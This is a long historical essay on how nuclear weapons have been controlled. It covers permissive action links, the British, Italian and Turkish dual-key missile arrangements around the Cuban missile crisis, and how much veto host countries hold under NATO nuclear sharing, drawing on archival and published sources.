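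It is still unclear whether the zeros were the actual code. The 1973 manual also mentions a "secure code" that the equipment passed on when the crew enabled the missiles. The real code may have been stored inside the launch center, and the zeros may have been only the switches' resting position. In that case the military's denial would be literally true. On either reading, though, the crews needed nothing from outside to open the lock, and the official history confirms Blair's account on that point. For some years, then, the lock on the Minuteman force added no one to the people who had to agree to a launch.

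That left the two-person rule, and Blair reports that crews regularly broke it by sleeping on duty while the Air Force ignored this. The locks came into use in 1977 for a related reason. The Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer sleep. With only one officer awake, a code from outside had to make up for the missing second check. Blair's earlier essay gives the impression that the locks came into use because he had warned about terrorists seizing a launch center, but the official history attributes them to the decision to let one officer sleep.

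McNamara knew the locks were installed and assumed they worked as he intended, which was an easy mistake to make. Inspecting them might not have corrected him, because a lock with its code left in place looks the same as one that is working. A useful test would have been to ask a crew to enable a missile without any message from higher command, using training equipment set up like the real thing. Anyone who depends on a lock that others operate should have it tested this way repeatedly, since the people who find the lock inconvenient are usually the ones who set it.

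### Time to recover a weapon

A PAL that works as intended mainly delays unauthorized use. The lock that Sandia was developing for the Jupiter missiles in 1962 would have taken an intruder able to dismantle a warhead two to four hours to defeat, and it offered no protection against sabotage. Livermore was working on a more elaborate system that would also resist tampering, but it needed several more years and would fit only new weapons. Modern locks are surely much better, and the disabling function brings them closer to Wiesner's fourth aim, although a thief who never detonates the bomb still has the nuclear material inside it.

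The value of a few hours' delay depends on who has taken the weapon. A deranged guard or a frightened lieutenant has no workshop and will probably give up or be in custody long before the lock fails. The delay may also be enough to stop a mutinous unit if someone outside notices quickly. A government that seizes a base on its own soil has engineers and can surround the site with troops, so the lock alone gives little protection against it.

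The lock might still have deterred that government from seizing a weapon. In July 1961, John Pender, a State Department lawyer, was considering an early version of the idea. He thought that a lock could not keep anyone from seizing a weapon but would probably remove the main motive for doing so, according to notes reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. This is plausible for plotters who know about the lock and want a usable bomb within days, but less plausible for a state that would be content to take the weapon apart and study it.

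The delay is useful only if someone raises the alarm and then either soldiers arrive in time or the custodians remove or disable the weapon themselves. In 1960, alongside new arming controls, the committee recommended that American custodians always have their own vehicles for evacuating warheads and their own means of destroying them. It also wanted a private radio network, because at one base the Americans were relying on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Colonels staging a revolt could have cut that base off by seizing the local telephone exchange. Lemnitzer promised in 1962 that better communications would be working by the end of the year.

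## Giving a second government a key: Thor and Jupiter missiles

A host country needed its own key to be able to stop a launch from its soil. Britain got one in 1958, when it agreed to take sixty American-built Thor missiles under a dual key, an arrangement in which two governments must each act before the weapon can be used. Italy and Turkey together took 45 Jupiters, a missile of the same class, under terms that are often also called dual key but gave the hosts less control. Both missiles had a range of about 1,500 miles and could reach the Soviet Union from their bases. The arrangements lasted only until August 1963, when the last of the missiles left service, but they were in place during the Cuban missile crisis.

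### What Britain agreed to

President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed in principle at Bermuda in March 1957 to base Thor missiles in Britain. According to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the Americans had proposed to man the sites themselves, which was politically awkward for the British government at home. The Royal Air Force (RAF) therefore operated the missiles, while the warheads stayed under American control, as US law required. The United States would pay all the dollar costs, and Britain set aside £10 million to build the sites.

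Much of the remaining negotiation concerned control. The Labour opposition was attacking the government for knowing so little about American nuclear operations in Britain. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) quotes an American diplomat's report that Britain wanted a paragraph which "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over any later missiles at American bases. By late January 1958 the draft contained a dual-key procedure, which offered Britain considerably more than the appearance of control.

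The two governments signed the agreement on February 22, 1958. They agreed to decide jointly whether to launch the missiles, in light of the circumstances at the time and their duty under the NATO treaty to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. The agreement left much unspecified, including what would happen if only one government wanted to fire. The keys settled that question, because the missiles could not be launched unless officers of both countries acted. Macmillan also had the Americans drop a clause that would have kept the agreement in force indefinitely.

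### Two keys and two chains of command

An American launch order started at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command and passed through its 7th Air Division in Britain to the squadrons. A British order went from the Air Ministry through RAF Bomber Command. The plan was for both orders to go out simultaneously. One RAF launch officer described the countdown to Twigge and Scott in five phases, which together took about fifteen minutes:

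1. The crew checked the equipment and the target data and started the countdown.
2. The shelter rolled back, the missile rose to the vertical, and the crew entered the target data.
3. The crew loaded the fuel and checked the data and valves again.
4. The missile switched to its own power supply, and the crew topped up the liquid oxygen if necessary.
5. Authenticated launch codes arrived, the officers turned their keys, and the engine started.

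The British officer's key started the launch, and the American officer's key armed the warhead. The RAF crew could pause with the missile upright but unfueled, eight minutes from launch, or fueled, two minutes from launch. A missile could stay fueled for only two hours before the liquid oxygen froze some of its components, and it then needed six hours to recover.

Under the original plan, the Americans would also have kept the warheads in a separate store until a crisis, which would have made their veto very strong but slow to lift. The force would have needed 57 hours to get ready if the warheads were at Lakenheath, an air base in eastern England, or 24 hours if they were at the main Thor bases. With warheads already on the missiles, it needed fifteen minutes. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and officials concluded that a Thor without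 its warhead would be of little value. The decision to fit the warheads to the missiles came in May 1960, and a Bomber Command directive later confirmed it.

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to the secretary of state that under this arrangement "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". He argued that if holding one key counted as exclusive custody, the ally with the other key could claim exclusive custody too. His committee's inspectors returned from Europe later that year with the same complaint about allied aircraft. To make the missiles ready, the government had given up a guarded building and a delay of at least a day, so the American veto depended on one officer and his key.

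### How well the keys held

The British and American vetoes were formally equal, but the British veto was harder to override at the launch site. Only one American officer took part in a launch, alongside an RAF crew, and the Thors never had permissive action links. Twigge and Scott therefore think it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed its missile without American consent during a crisis, though they found no suggestion that any crew contemplated doing so. They consider it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, since a lone officer could hardly raise, fuel and fire a missile against the crew's wishes.

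The separation between the keys reportedly sometimes failed. The best-supported report concerns an accident in 1960, when an RAF launch officer leaned on the American keyway and armed a Thor. Technicians from the US Air Force and from Douglas, the manufacturer, then corrected the fault on every missile. The story comes from a letter that a squadron leader wrote to the two historians decades later, though people don't easily misremember a detail as specific as a repair to the whole force. According to a British record from September 1962, which is closer to the events but vaguer, Britain had learned that a particular combination of accidents could once have launched many American missiles at the same time. The passage that Twigge and Scott quote from it does not name Thor.

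Another launch officer wrote to them that devising ways around dual control was "a game we all played", which they take to have been a constructive attempt to find its weak points. The same officer recalled that the American key was normally locked in a safe, but that during the Cuban missile crisis American officers wore their keys around their necks, as the RAF officers did.

None of these letters describes one man holding both keys. If the accident happened as reported, the more serious weakness was that the American lock could open without a key. An inspector who only counted the keys and checked who carried them would have missed this.

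### The Jupiters in Italy and Turkey

The Jupiters came under NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, while the Thors stayed outside NATO's command, under the American and British governments. American custodians held the warheads, and the host country's air force was to provide the crews.

| | Thor in Britain | Jupiter in Italy | Jupiter in Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 60 | 30 | 15 |
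| Warheads | American custody | American custody | American custody |
| Crews in October 1962 | RAF | Italian Air Force | Turkish crews had just taken over the first of five launch positions |
| Command | American and British chains in parallel | NATO's supreme commander | NATO's supreme commander |
| Host's part in a launch | Its own key and its own orders | Consent, under a dual key | Disputed |
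| Who decided to end it | Britain, in July 1962 | United States, with Italy agreeing afterwards | United States, with Turkey agreeing afterwards |

Italy had wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, according to the National Security Archive. Italy seems to have obtained this, at least on paper. In early 1963 an Italian government review described the Jupiters as under a dual key, so that using them required the consent of both governments.

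The Turkish case is much less clear. WMD Junction's *Turkey and the Backpack Bombs* also describes a dual-key arrangement, but explains it as a requirement for American authorization, which shows that Washington had a veto but not that Turkey did. In *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey*, Criss (1997) writes that Turkish personnel would not have operated on a "double-key basis" and doubts whether the Turkish head of government would have had any part in the decision. She says this in passing and cites no document for it.

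The timetable supports her for most of the deployment. The first launch position became operational in November 1961, but the Turkish Air Force did not take one over until October 19, 1962, three days after Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Before then, a Turkish officer is unlikely to have held a key that gave him real control over a launch. Even Macmillan's private secretary did not know how the arrangement worked, and on October 28 he was still asking the White House whether Turks or Americans manned the missiles.

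Some American officials had been content with a slow handover. In February 1959, when members of the State Department worried that Turkey might misuse the missiles, NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, replied that the United States could "drag out indefinitely" the period in which American personnel had to be present. As long as Americans were training the crews, the United States kept a form of control that did not have to be written into any agreement.

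Turkey had also bargained less than Britain. It accepted the American draft in September 1959 without changing a word, whereas the British had spent eighteen months negotiating theirs. The agreement took effect that October, and neither government published it. Criss found that Turkish newspapers wrote of "rockets" and that no public Turkish document of the time referred to nuclear warheads. Public argument over Thor had pushed British ministers to demand physical control, but Turkish ministers faced no such pressure. The Turkish foreign minister was also eager to sign before he left for New York, where Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would be.

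### Raising the alert without the other key

On Saturday, October 27, 1962, American military action against Cuba seemed perhaps two days away. At eleven that morning Macmillan told Sir Thomas Pike, the head of the RAF, that he wanted no visible preparations and no alert of Bomber Command, but that it should be ready to act if necessary. Pike passed this on to Bomber Command's chief, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross. At about one o'clock Cross ordered a precautionary alert, which he could do without asking a politician. His command soon had 59 of the 60 Thors at fifteen minutes' readiness.

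This was a smaller step than it sounds. Richards, in *Time Is No Longer Our Ally*, cites a December 1961 Air Staff memorandum stating that 45 to 50 Thors were always at fifteen minutes' readiness, and a letter from Cross giving the normal figure as 54 by late 1962. Twigge and Scott give a lower peacetime figure of 39 missiles at about thirty minutes' readiness. On Richards's figures, Cross's telephone instructions added between five and fourteen missiles.

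In a well-known memoir, Cross's senior staff officer, Stewart Menaul, wrote that Cross raised the alert on his own initiative in the early hours, under cover of an exercise. But the command's records show that the exercise had taken place in September and that the alert followed Pike's meeting with Macmillan. Memories of that weekend are often more dramatic than the files, and Woolven's *Selected Chronology of the RAF and the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* sets the two side by side. Several bomber crews remembered sitting in their cockpits five minutes from takeoff, but Richards could not find that order in the records. The evidence that some Thor crews raised their missiles, and perhaps fueled them, is also contested. Richards found no official source for a higher state of readiness than fifteen minutes, though the files may be incomplete.

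Cross apparently readied missiles carrying American warheads without consulting the Americans. He later recalled that he could get no answer from Strategic Air Command or the Air Ministry during the crisis. The 7th Air Division must have noticed, since its officers were at the sites. But Scott Sagan, who studied American nuclear accidents, found no sign in the available records that senior people in Washington knew Britain's nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. Those same people were closely watching the Soviet missiles in Cuba and treating their readiness as a sign that Moscow might use them. The American key let Washington veto the arming of a Thor but not the earlier steps, which an enemy may react to in a crisis.

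### Kennedy and the Jupiter custodians

Kennedy was more worried about the Jupiters. He feared that if he attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might strike the missiles in Turkey in return, and someone there might fire them. On October 20 he told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to have the Joint Chiefs send new orders forbidding any launch without the president's direct authorization, even under attack. Two days later Nitze reported that the Chiefs saw no need, because such instructions already existed. The conversation appears in History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out*.

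Nitze then added that, according to the Chiefs, a Soviet nuclear attack on NATO required the immediate execution of the "EDP". Kennedy asked what that was, and Nitze explained that it was the European Defense Plan, "which is nuclear war". The Chiefs were telling the president both that nothing could be launched without his order and that a Soviet nuclear attack would require everything to be launched at once. Kennedy said he did not think they should accept the Chiefs' word, and told Nitze to do it again.

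Within an hour, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent NATO's commander an urgent message that nobody was to fire the Jupiters in Turkey or Italy without the president's specific authorization. If an attack came and anyone tried to fire the missiles without that authorization, the American custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable" the weapons.

The last instruction went well beyond withholding a key, because a custodian who wrecks the warhead no longer has to worry about whether the lock will hold. The order also guarded against Americans who might fire automatically under the war plan, which seems to have been Kennedy's main fear in the conversation with Nitze. The United States could carry it out without Italian or Turkish agreement, so custody of the warheads gave it a second kind of veto that the hosts could not match.

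### Trading the missiles away

Kennedy had considered removing the Turkish Jupiters a year and a half earlier, and that time he consulted Turkey. In May 1961 Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised the idea in Ankara with Selim Sarper, the Turkish foreign minister. Sarper objected that parliament had only just approved Turkey's share of the cost, and that withdrawal would hurt morale until American submarines with Polaris missiles could take over in the Mediterranean, which would not be before the spring of 1963. Kennedy agreed to wait. After a hard meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna that June, he also worried that canceling might look weak. Turkey did not yet have a working missile or a key, so its influence came from being consulted.

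On October 27, 1962, Khrushchev publicly demanded the withdrawal of the missiles from Turkey in exchange for his own from Cuba, and the Turkish government publicly refused. Kennedy told his advisers that the United States could not propose the withdrawal but the Turks could, and that someone should tell them about the danger they were in. Nobody told them in time, and Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, instead met the Soviet ambassador and promised that the Jupiters would be out of Turkey in four or five months. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls this a hedged promise, but Kennedy kept it. He concealed the bargain from the American public and the rest of NATO, according to *What the U.S. gave up to avert the Cuban missile crisis*, UNC Press' summary of Philip Nash's book on the Jupiters.

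Washington had already promised to remove the missiles from Turkey, but it still needed the host governments' agreement. The bargain did not mention Italy, but the missiles there had to go too, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous. American officials told both countries that Polaris submarines would replace obsolete missiles. This explanation left out the bargain, but it was true that the Jupiters were obsolete, since they stood in the open on fixed sites where an enemy could easily have destroyed them before launch.

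Both host governments understood that giving up the missiles meant losing shared control. An Italian review from early 1963, summarized by the National Security Archive, warned that Italy would lose the particular status it had gained by accepting the missiles. It proposed extending the dual key to the Polaris submarines, perhaps with mixed crews. The Turkish foreign minister also asked about "bilateral control of the new weapon". The United States refused to put Turkish officers or sailors on the submarines. It instead offered Turkish and Italian officers a role in selecting Polaris targets at NATO headquarters, which let them advise on targets but gave them no veto over launches.

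Both countries had some leverage in these talks. The Turkish general staff had the final say within Turkey and could have stalled. To win it over, Washington reversed planned cuts in military aid, promised early delivery of F-104 fighter-bombers and sent a Polaris submarine to visit Izmir. The last Jupiter in Turkey was taken down on April 24, 1963. In 1970 İsmet İnönü, who had been prime minister during the crisis, told parliament that Turkey had learned in 1963 of a deal between Washington and Moscow.

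If Turkey had a key, it could have refused to fire the missiles. But the decision that affected Turkey most during the Cuban missile crisis was whether the missiles would stay, and a key would have given it no say in that.

Britain was in a stronger position because it owned and ran the Thors. In July 1962, before the crisis, a British cabinet committee decided to retire them, and Britain informed the Americans only afterwards. After the crisis Cross asked to postpone the retirement by at least a year, but the defence minister kept to the schedule.

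Macmillan could therefore make a credible offer of his own on October 26, when he suggested to Kennedy that Britain immobilize the Thors under United Nations supervision while the powers negotiated over Cuba. British experts thought it would be enough to take the missiles off their ramps and store them apart, where inspectors could see that the ramps were empty. Kennedy promised to have the idea examined. By Sunday morning, the White House had told London that it thought the timing was wrong, and Macmillan's own colleagues were worried about an "appeasement flavour". Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, argued strongly against anything that made Britain look like the first to give in. Britain could have immobilized its missiles without American help, but its government did not want to face the diplomatic consequences of doing so alone.

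### Cruise missiles and the price of a key

The dual key became a political issue in Britain again in 1983, as the United States prepared to station 160 ground-launched cruise missiles there. American crews would operate the missiles, but the government's opponents and some of its supporters wanted a British key. Britain could have had a dual key on roughly the 1958 terms, owning and manning the missiles while the Americans kept the warheads.

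In February 1983, Lord Kennet asked what it would cost to have a British "finger on the safety catch". Lord Belstead replied for the government that providing the missiles would take about £1,000 million in capital, or about £6.25 million per missile, plus tens of millions a year (Hansard, 1983).

Kennet had asked about a safety catch, but Belstead gave the price of a missile force. Locks were cheap by comparison, even after two decades of inflation. In 1962 Wiesner had estimated that putting them on nearly every American weapon in or near NATO Europe would cost $23.4 million. Belstead's comparison with Thor was also inexact. He said that Britain had owned the Thors and paid nearly all the cost of owning and running them. But if the museum's account of the 1957 terms is right, the United States had paid the dollar costs, which must have included much of the price of the American-built missiles,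 whereas in 1983 Britain would have had to buy the missiles itself.

Margaret Thatcher's government relied instead on an understanding from Truman and Churchill's time that any emergency use of American bases in Britain would be a joint decision. Ministers maintained that this already gave Britain an effective veto and had satisfied every government since. On that view, a key would have been very expensive and added only a public sign of distrust in an ally.

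The Cuban crisis is a reason to doubt that a promise to consult is worth as much as a key. On October 26, 1962, Kennedy assured Macmillan that he would telephone before doing anything drastic. Caccia advised the next morning that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted", and Macmillan himself expected that he might only be informed. Caccia thought that Kennedy would already have decided by the time he called, and that a request for delay would only persuade him that Britain had lost its nerve. Kennedy's promise concerned an attack on Cuba. Britain had a much stronger claim to be heard about a launch from its own soil, but a president with minutes to decide would have had even less time to listen.

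A British key would not necessarily have been better. A single British officer holding a key beside each American cruise missile crew would have been like the lone American at a Thor site, outnumbered by people who knew the equipment and could have taken the key from him. The RAF's veto over Thor was reliable because a launch required the work of its crews. This is the best argument for the government's view that a real key meant owning and manning the missiles, although ministers mostly argued from cost.

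A coded lock could have replaced the crews to some extent. If London had held the code, an American unit would have needed time and tools to get past the lock, and Britain might have noticed. But Britain would have needed its own engineers to examine the lock, since an officer's elbow had once accidentally armed a Thor, and to check that nobody had left a working code at the base. It would also have had to decide what the code should control. A lock on launching gives the host no say over alerts, moving the missiles out of their base or withdrawing them, so a host that wants a say in those decisions has to write that into the agreement separately.

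Even a sound lock helps only a government that is prepared to refuse, and Caccia's advice shows how reluctant an ally can be to do so. A key still has a clear advantage over a promise, because a prime minister who cannot decide, or cannot bear to say no, can prevent the launch by doing nothing. With only a promise, the prime minister would have to object in time, and the president could still ignore the objection.

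## How much veto host countries hold under NATO nuclear sharing

Under NATO nuclear sharing, allies provide aircraft and bases for American bombs that stay in American custody. The practice outlasted the Thor and Jupiter missiles and continues on a much smaller scale. NATO had eleven nuclear systems in Europe in 1971 and only one by 2017, according to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group*. The remaining system is the B61, a bomb dropped by fighter aircraft. No host country is known to have a key to it. Hosts have written promises from the United States and the practical advantage of supplying the pilots and runways.

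### Who can refuse at each step

According to a NATO factsheet from February 2022, a nuclear mission needs "explicit political approval" from the Nuclear Planning Group and authorization from the American president and the British prime minister. American custodians then release the bomb to an allied crew, which flies it to the target.

The Nuclear Planning Group includes every NATO member except France. NATO decides by consensus, so in principle any of the group's 31 governments could hold up the approval. A refusal would have only political force, because the North Atlantic Treaty lets each member respond to an attack individually and with "such action as it deems necessary". The United States could still drop its own bombs from its own aircraft, but it could not call this a NATO mission.

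It is also uncertain whether anyone would consult the Group. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, Michaels's study of declassified NATO files, found that the Group dealt only with peacetime policy during the Cold War. Wartime consultation was the responsibility of the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body, or of a defence committee that met without France. A 1985 American report concluded that consultation was not mandatory and that the chain of command did not require it before a release of nuclear weapons. NATO may have tightened the rule since, or the factsheet may describe what would happen in a slow and orderly crisis.

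The US president can block a nuclear mission both legally and physically, because Americans hold the bombs and the codes. The British prime minister's role is harder to explain. In Cold War procedure, allies sent their views to the two "nuclear powers", Britain and the United States, which then announced their decisions. NATO's 2022 wording, which calls for the prime minister's authorization, may be left over from that procedure. If a prime minister withheld authorization for an American bomb in Belgium, the political damage would be serious, but no known British officer or code could stop the American custodians from releasing the bomb to the aircraft.

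The American custodians must refuse to hand over a bomb until they receive a valid American order. The host also has some physical power at this stage, because its own troops usually surround the custodians. Under a 1962 agreement with Italy, Italian forces guarded the weapons from outside and transported them within the country. Today's bombs are stored in vaults beneath the aircraft shelters, so road transport matters less, but a host government could still stop the mission by parking trucks across the runway. The United States would then have to use a weapon from somewhere else.

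The government whose pilots fly the aircraft has the last chance to refuse. It can physically stop them from carrying out the mission by keeping them on the ground, provided that the squadron obeys it. European officials worried that their units might instead act on orders from NATO's supreme commander without consulting their own governments. In 1967 West Germany proposed that its government should have to confirm any limited nuclear use by German forces under the supreme commander. If an ally refused, the United States could send its own fighters from another country, bombers from home or a missile from a submarine.

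Using an American nuclear bomb carried by a Dutch aircraft requires the cooperation of both the American and Dutch governments. The other members of the Nuclear Planning Group may influence those governments, but they cannot veto the bomb's use.

### What the promises to consult cover

The American promise to Britain was weak at first. During talks with Prime Minister Clement Attlee in December 1950, Truman made a statement about using the bomb and then corrected it, and American officials wanted the original statement deleted from the record. State Department staff told the British that the official position was in the joint communiqué, "no more and no less". According to a State Department (1952) staff study, Truman had said in the communiqué only that he wished to keep Attlee informed of developments that might lead to the bomb's use.

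Truman and Winston Churchill went further on January 9, 1952. They stated in a communiqué that London and Washington would decide together whether American bases in Britain could be used in an emergency, "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time" (Truman Library, 1952). The last phrase can mean only that the two leaders would consider the facts, but it also gives a president room to argue that there was no time for a joint decision. Eisenhower thought the United States could not disregard British views in a war that began in the ordinary way. After an attack like Pearl Harbor, he said, "We should then have to act at once".

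The promise was also narrow. Asked about British bases in Cyprus, Churchill told Parliament that it applied to bases in the United Kingdom (Hansard, 1952). When Macmillan was asked about American bombers on fifteen-minute alert, he said it did not cover the readiness of forces at those bases (Hansard, 1957). By 1961 the two governments understood that the president and prime minister would speak personally before forces in Britain used American nuclear weapons. In 1965 they extended this understanding to NATO-assigned forces in British waters, but American officials noted that it did not cover such forces elsewhere.

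Because the 1952 wording does not single out nuclear weapons, a conventional raid gives some idea of how it works. In 1986 Margaret Thatcher agreed that American F-111s could bomb Libya from British bases. France and Spain refused to let the aircraft cross their territory, so the F-111s flew around both countries and the raid went ahead. Britain's consent mattered more because the aircraft were already in Britain.

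The other allies got their first common rules at Athens in May 1962. Under the Athens guidelines, the duty to consult depended on what the Soviet Union did:

- After a nuclear attack on NATO, the chances of consulting would be "extremely limited".
- After a large conventional attack, NATO "anticipated" that consultation would take place.
- After a smaller or more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold, a decision to use nuclear weapons "would be subject to prior consultation" in the Council.

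The duty was also subject to a general escape clause, "time and circumstances permitting", so it was firmest in the slowest crises. Even then, it was only a duty to listen, and the guidelines gave no procedure for it. General Lyman Lemnitzer, by then NATO's commander, was asked what he did with requests for nuclear release during a 1966 exercise. He said he put them on the secretary general's desk.

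Officials had looked for a voting rule without finding one. In early 1962 NATO's secretary general, Dirk Stikker, proposed weighted votes or a decision by a small group of states, and the United States accepted neither. The strategist Klaus Knorr suggested a wartime committee of five that would decide by majority. Three non-nuclear states could then have outvoted both nuclear powers and authorized the use of those powers' weapons. Michaels calls this scarcely credible, and it is hard to see how the three would have enforced their decision.

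In 1968 the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected: those where the weapons would be used or launched, those providing the warheads, and those providing or manning the aircraft or missiles. A host usually qualified, but so did the United States, often on two grounds.

Bilateral promises varied widely. In 1960 Norway asked that its allies not use nuclear weapons against targets on its territory without its approval. Norstad, then NATO's commander, offered to obtain approval "to the maximum practicable extent". West Germany reached a consultation agreement with the United States during Lyndon Johnson's presidency and asked Richard Nixon for further reassurance. From 1971 Britain had to consult the German chancellor before releasing British weapons stored in Germany, but did not need the chancellor's agreement. France did not pledge to consult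 West Germany until 1986, and never settled how the consultation would work.

In 1969 American officials openly argued against anything firmer because an enemy must not think it could paralyze the alliance by destroying one channel of consultation. They also wanted to protect the president's freedom of action. But a National Security Archive document from that January shows that officials worried allies would take continued reluctance as unwillingness to share decisions.

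Some hosts were ambivalent about having a veto too. West German officials thought several fingers on the "safety catch" would weaken deterrence, and that a slow decision could mean more destruction inside Germany. In the 1950s, some Danish officials feared that if the public learned Denmark had influence over nuclear use, it would demand that the government always say no.

### Italy's consent agreement

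Italy obtained the strongest written terms on host-country consent. According to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, neither the Italian nor the West German government asked in the 1950s when or how the United States might use the nuclear weapons it stored on their soil. But the Jupiter missile agreement gave Italy a right of consent, and in 1961 its government wanted the same right over every American nuclear weapon in the country.

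Washington tried to avoid giving Italy a written right of consent. In a July telegram, the State Department (1961) told the embassy in Rome to argue that Italy already had a real voice through NATO procedures. Officials feared that other allies would ask for equal treatment, and that a written right could lead to requests for "physical operational control procedures" to make it effective.

In September the American ambassador, Frederick Reinhardt, advised giving way. He wrote that Italy had been very accommodating and had accepted American nuclear weapons at Aviano air base without giving even informal approval. But if the United States made the Italians suspicious, they could limit the number of weapons by restricting storage space, since the draft agreement required their consent to each location. Reinhardt and Norstad both thought Italy had a legitimate claim, although Norstad preferred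 the word "consultation" to "agreement".

The United States and Italy agreed in notes exchanged on January 13, 1962 that the decision to use the weapons stockpiled in Italy "will be taken only in agreement with" both governments (U.S. Embassy in Rome, *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements*, 1962). The notes contain no exception for lack of time. The governments would take account of the circumstances and their duties under the NATO treaty, and either could ask for a review if NATO adopted new procedures.

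The notes did not give Italy a lock or a code, and they left the Americans responsible for taking weapons out of Italy when NATO's commander wanted them elsewhere in Europe. Italy's consent covered weapons in Italy, so Washington could probably have avoided the requirement by moving a bomb to another country first. The two governments may since have replaced the text, and few comparable texts are public. The American government released a 1968 compendium of its nuclear arrangements with other states with most of the contents cut, as Burr complained.

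### Five different vetoes

People who argue about whether hosts have "a veto" are often talking about different decisions. The table separates five of them.

| Veto over | Strength | Evidence | What Washington can do without the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationing | Strong, if Washington asks | Denmark and Norway refused peacetime stationing in 1957; Canada's last American warheads left in 1984 | Put the weapons in another country |
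| Use by the host's own aircraft | Strong and physical | The host commands the pilots; no ally has ever faced the order | Use American aircraft or missiles |
| Use from its territory by American aircraft | Written down in Britain and Italy, weaker elsewhere | The texts of 1952 and 1962; Norstad's qualified promise to Norway | Launch from another country or from the sea |
| Use elsewhere | Almost none | In 1962 Washington promised to consult the Council on use anywhere, if time permitted | Go ahead |
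| Withdrawal | None on paper | Bombs left Greece in 2001 and Britain by about 2008 | Remove the weapons, with some help from the host |

The first veto includes the power to have weapons removed. In 1959 Charles de Gaulle refused to accept American nuclear weapons in France unless he had control over them, so the United States moved its nuclear fighter-bombers to Britain and West Germany. A host government cannot use this veto if the United States does not consult it. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes a Kennedy-era document on American deployments in countries whose governments Washington thought it did not need to consult.

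A host may also decide that using the power would do it too much harm. In 2009 a new German coalition agreed to seek the removal of the American nuclear bombs from Germany, but it took the matter to its allies instead of simply telling the United States to remove them. NATO reviewed its nuclear posture in 2012 and kept the bombs, which are still in Germany.

Countries hosting American cruise missiles had an unplanned, partial physical veto over launches from their territory. British ministers decided against a dual key for the missiles in 1983, partly because Italy would then want one too. But crews were supposed to drive the missiles out of their bases before firing, which required the host government's cooperation. American Senate investigators called this "an effective potential veto" in 1985. However, crews could also fire from inside the base, and NATO's commander had advance authority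 to disperse the missiles if a nuclear attack seemed imminent.

Allies tried to get some control over withdrawal. In April 1962 they wanted the guidelines to protect them against a unilateral American reduction, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Nuclear Arms*. At Athens they received an assurance that the United States would continue to make the necessary weapons available. Less than a year later, the United States was removing the Jupiters under a deal it had hidden from them. The withdrawals from Greece and Britain were not announced, so it is unclear who asked for them.

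### Real influence or a symbol

The argument that host countries have real influence starts with planning. Allies help write the plans long before any order to fire, and a president in a crisis mostly chooses among existing plans. In 1969 Britain and West Germany were drafting NATO's guidelines for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, the decision that most worried the hosts. NATO argues that sharing gives allies a role in nuclear policy that they would not otherwise have.

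West Germany also had a kind of veto that was not written into any agreement, because a US president would have needed its help with the rest of the war. NATO members choose how much to contribute to a common defence, so a president who overrode the West German government on nuclear use during a land war in Germany would have risked losing the support of its army. That risk would have given West Germany the most influence in a long conventional war and almost no influence after a surprise nuclear attack.

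Those who think sharing is largely symbolic can cite Washington's consistent refusal to commit itself. In 1968 NATO's staff sent governments a questionnaire on who would decide and how, and only the United States, among the allies in the planning group, chose not to answer. American officials noted the next year that they would have no obligation to consult NATO about a request from its commander "unless and until the US tentatively decided to grant" it. In 1974 Donald Rumsfeld told the allies that consultation was not meant to produce a collective view.

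NATO's exercises also suggest that governments did little to practice the political stage. After a large exercise in 1977, American assessors complained that players tended to skip the complicated process of getting fifteen nations to go to war together. The political authorities took no part in Able Archer, the 1983 exercise that rehearsed nuclear release.

The military need for the bombs has since shrunk. BASIC (2018), a British-American research group, argues that the bombs kept much of their value for alliance cohesion after their mission became less clear. If they mainly serve to show allied unity, a host country's main leverage is that it could embarrass Washington by leaving the sharing arrangement.

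Nuclear sharing seems to give host countries real influence over where the bombs are kept and what the plans contain, and a reliable right to keep their own pilots out of a nuclear strike. Their say over whether the weapons are used is closer to symbolic, because the United States can deliver a weapon by other means and has never agreed that the alliance could stop it from doing so.

### New aircraft and possible new hosts

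Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey operate aircraft for NATO's nuclear-sharing mission, with Turkey in a reserve role, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe* (2026). Outside analysts usually estimate that there are roughly a hundred American nuclear bombs in Europe. Coups and wars in host countries, such as those affecting Greece in 1974 and Turkey's Incirlik base in 2016, create a separate physical security problem.

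Britain is joining them. In June 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that Britain would buy twelve F-35A fighters that can carry the B61. The Royal Air Force had given up its own nuclear bombs in 1998, which left Britain with only its Trident submarines. Britain will be able to keep the new aircraft on the ground, but it won't be able to use the B61s unless the United States releases them.

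American nuclear bombs may already be back at Lakenheath. In July 2025 a US transport aircraft flew there from a New Mexico base that has a large nuclear weapons store, and several analysts concluded that it had delivered bombs. *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026) lists Britain among the countries where the United States keeps them. At the end of July 2026, the German broadcaster n-tv still treated the question as open (*Rutte*, 2026), and the American and British governments do not comment on where nuclear weapons are. Any bombs at Lakenheath would be for the American fighters there, so Britain's say over them would rest on the 1952 understanding.

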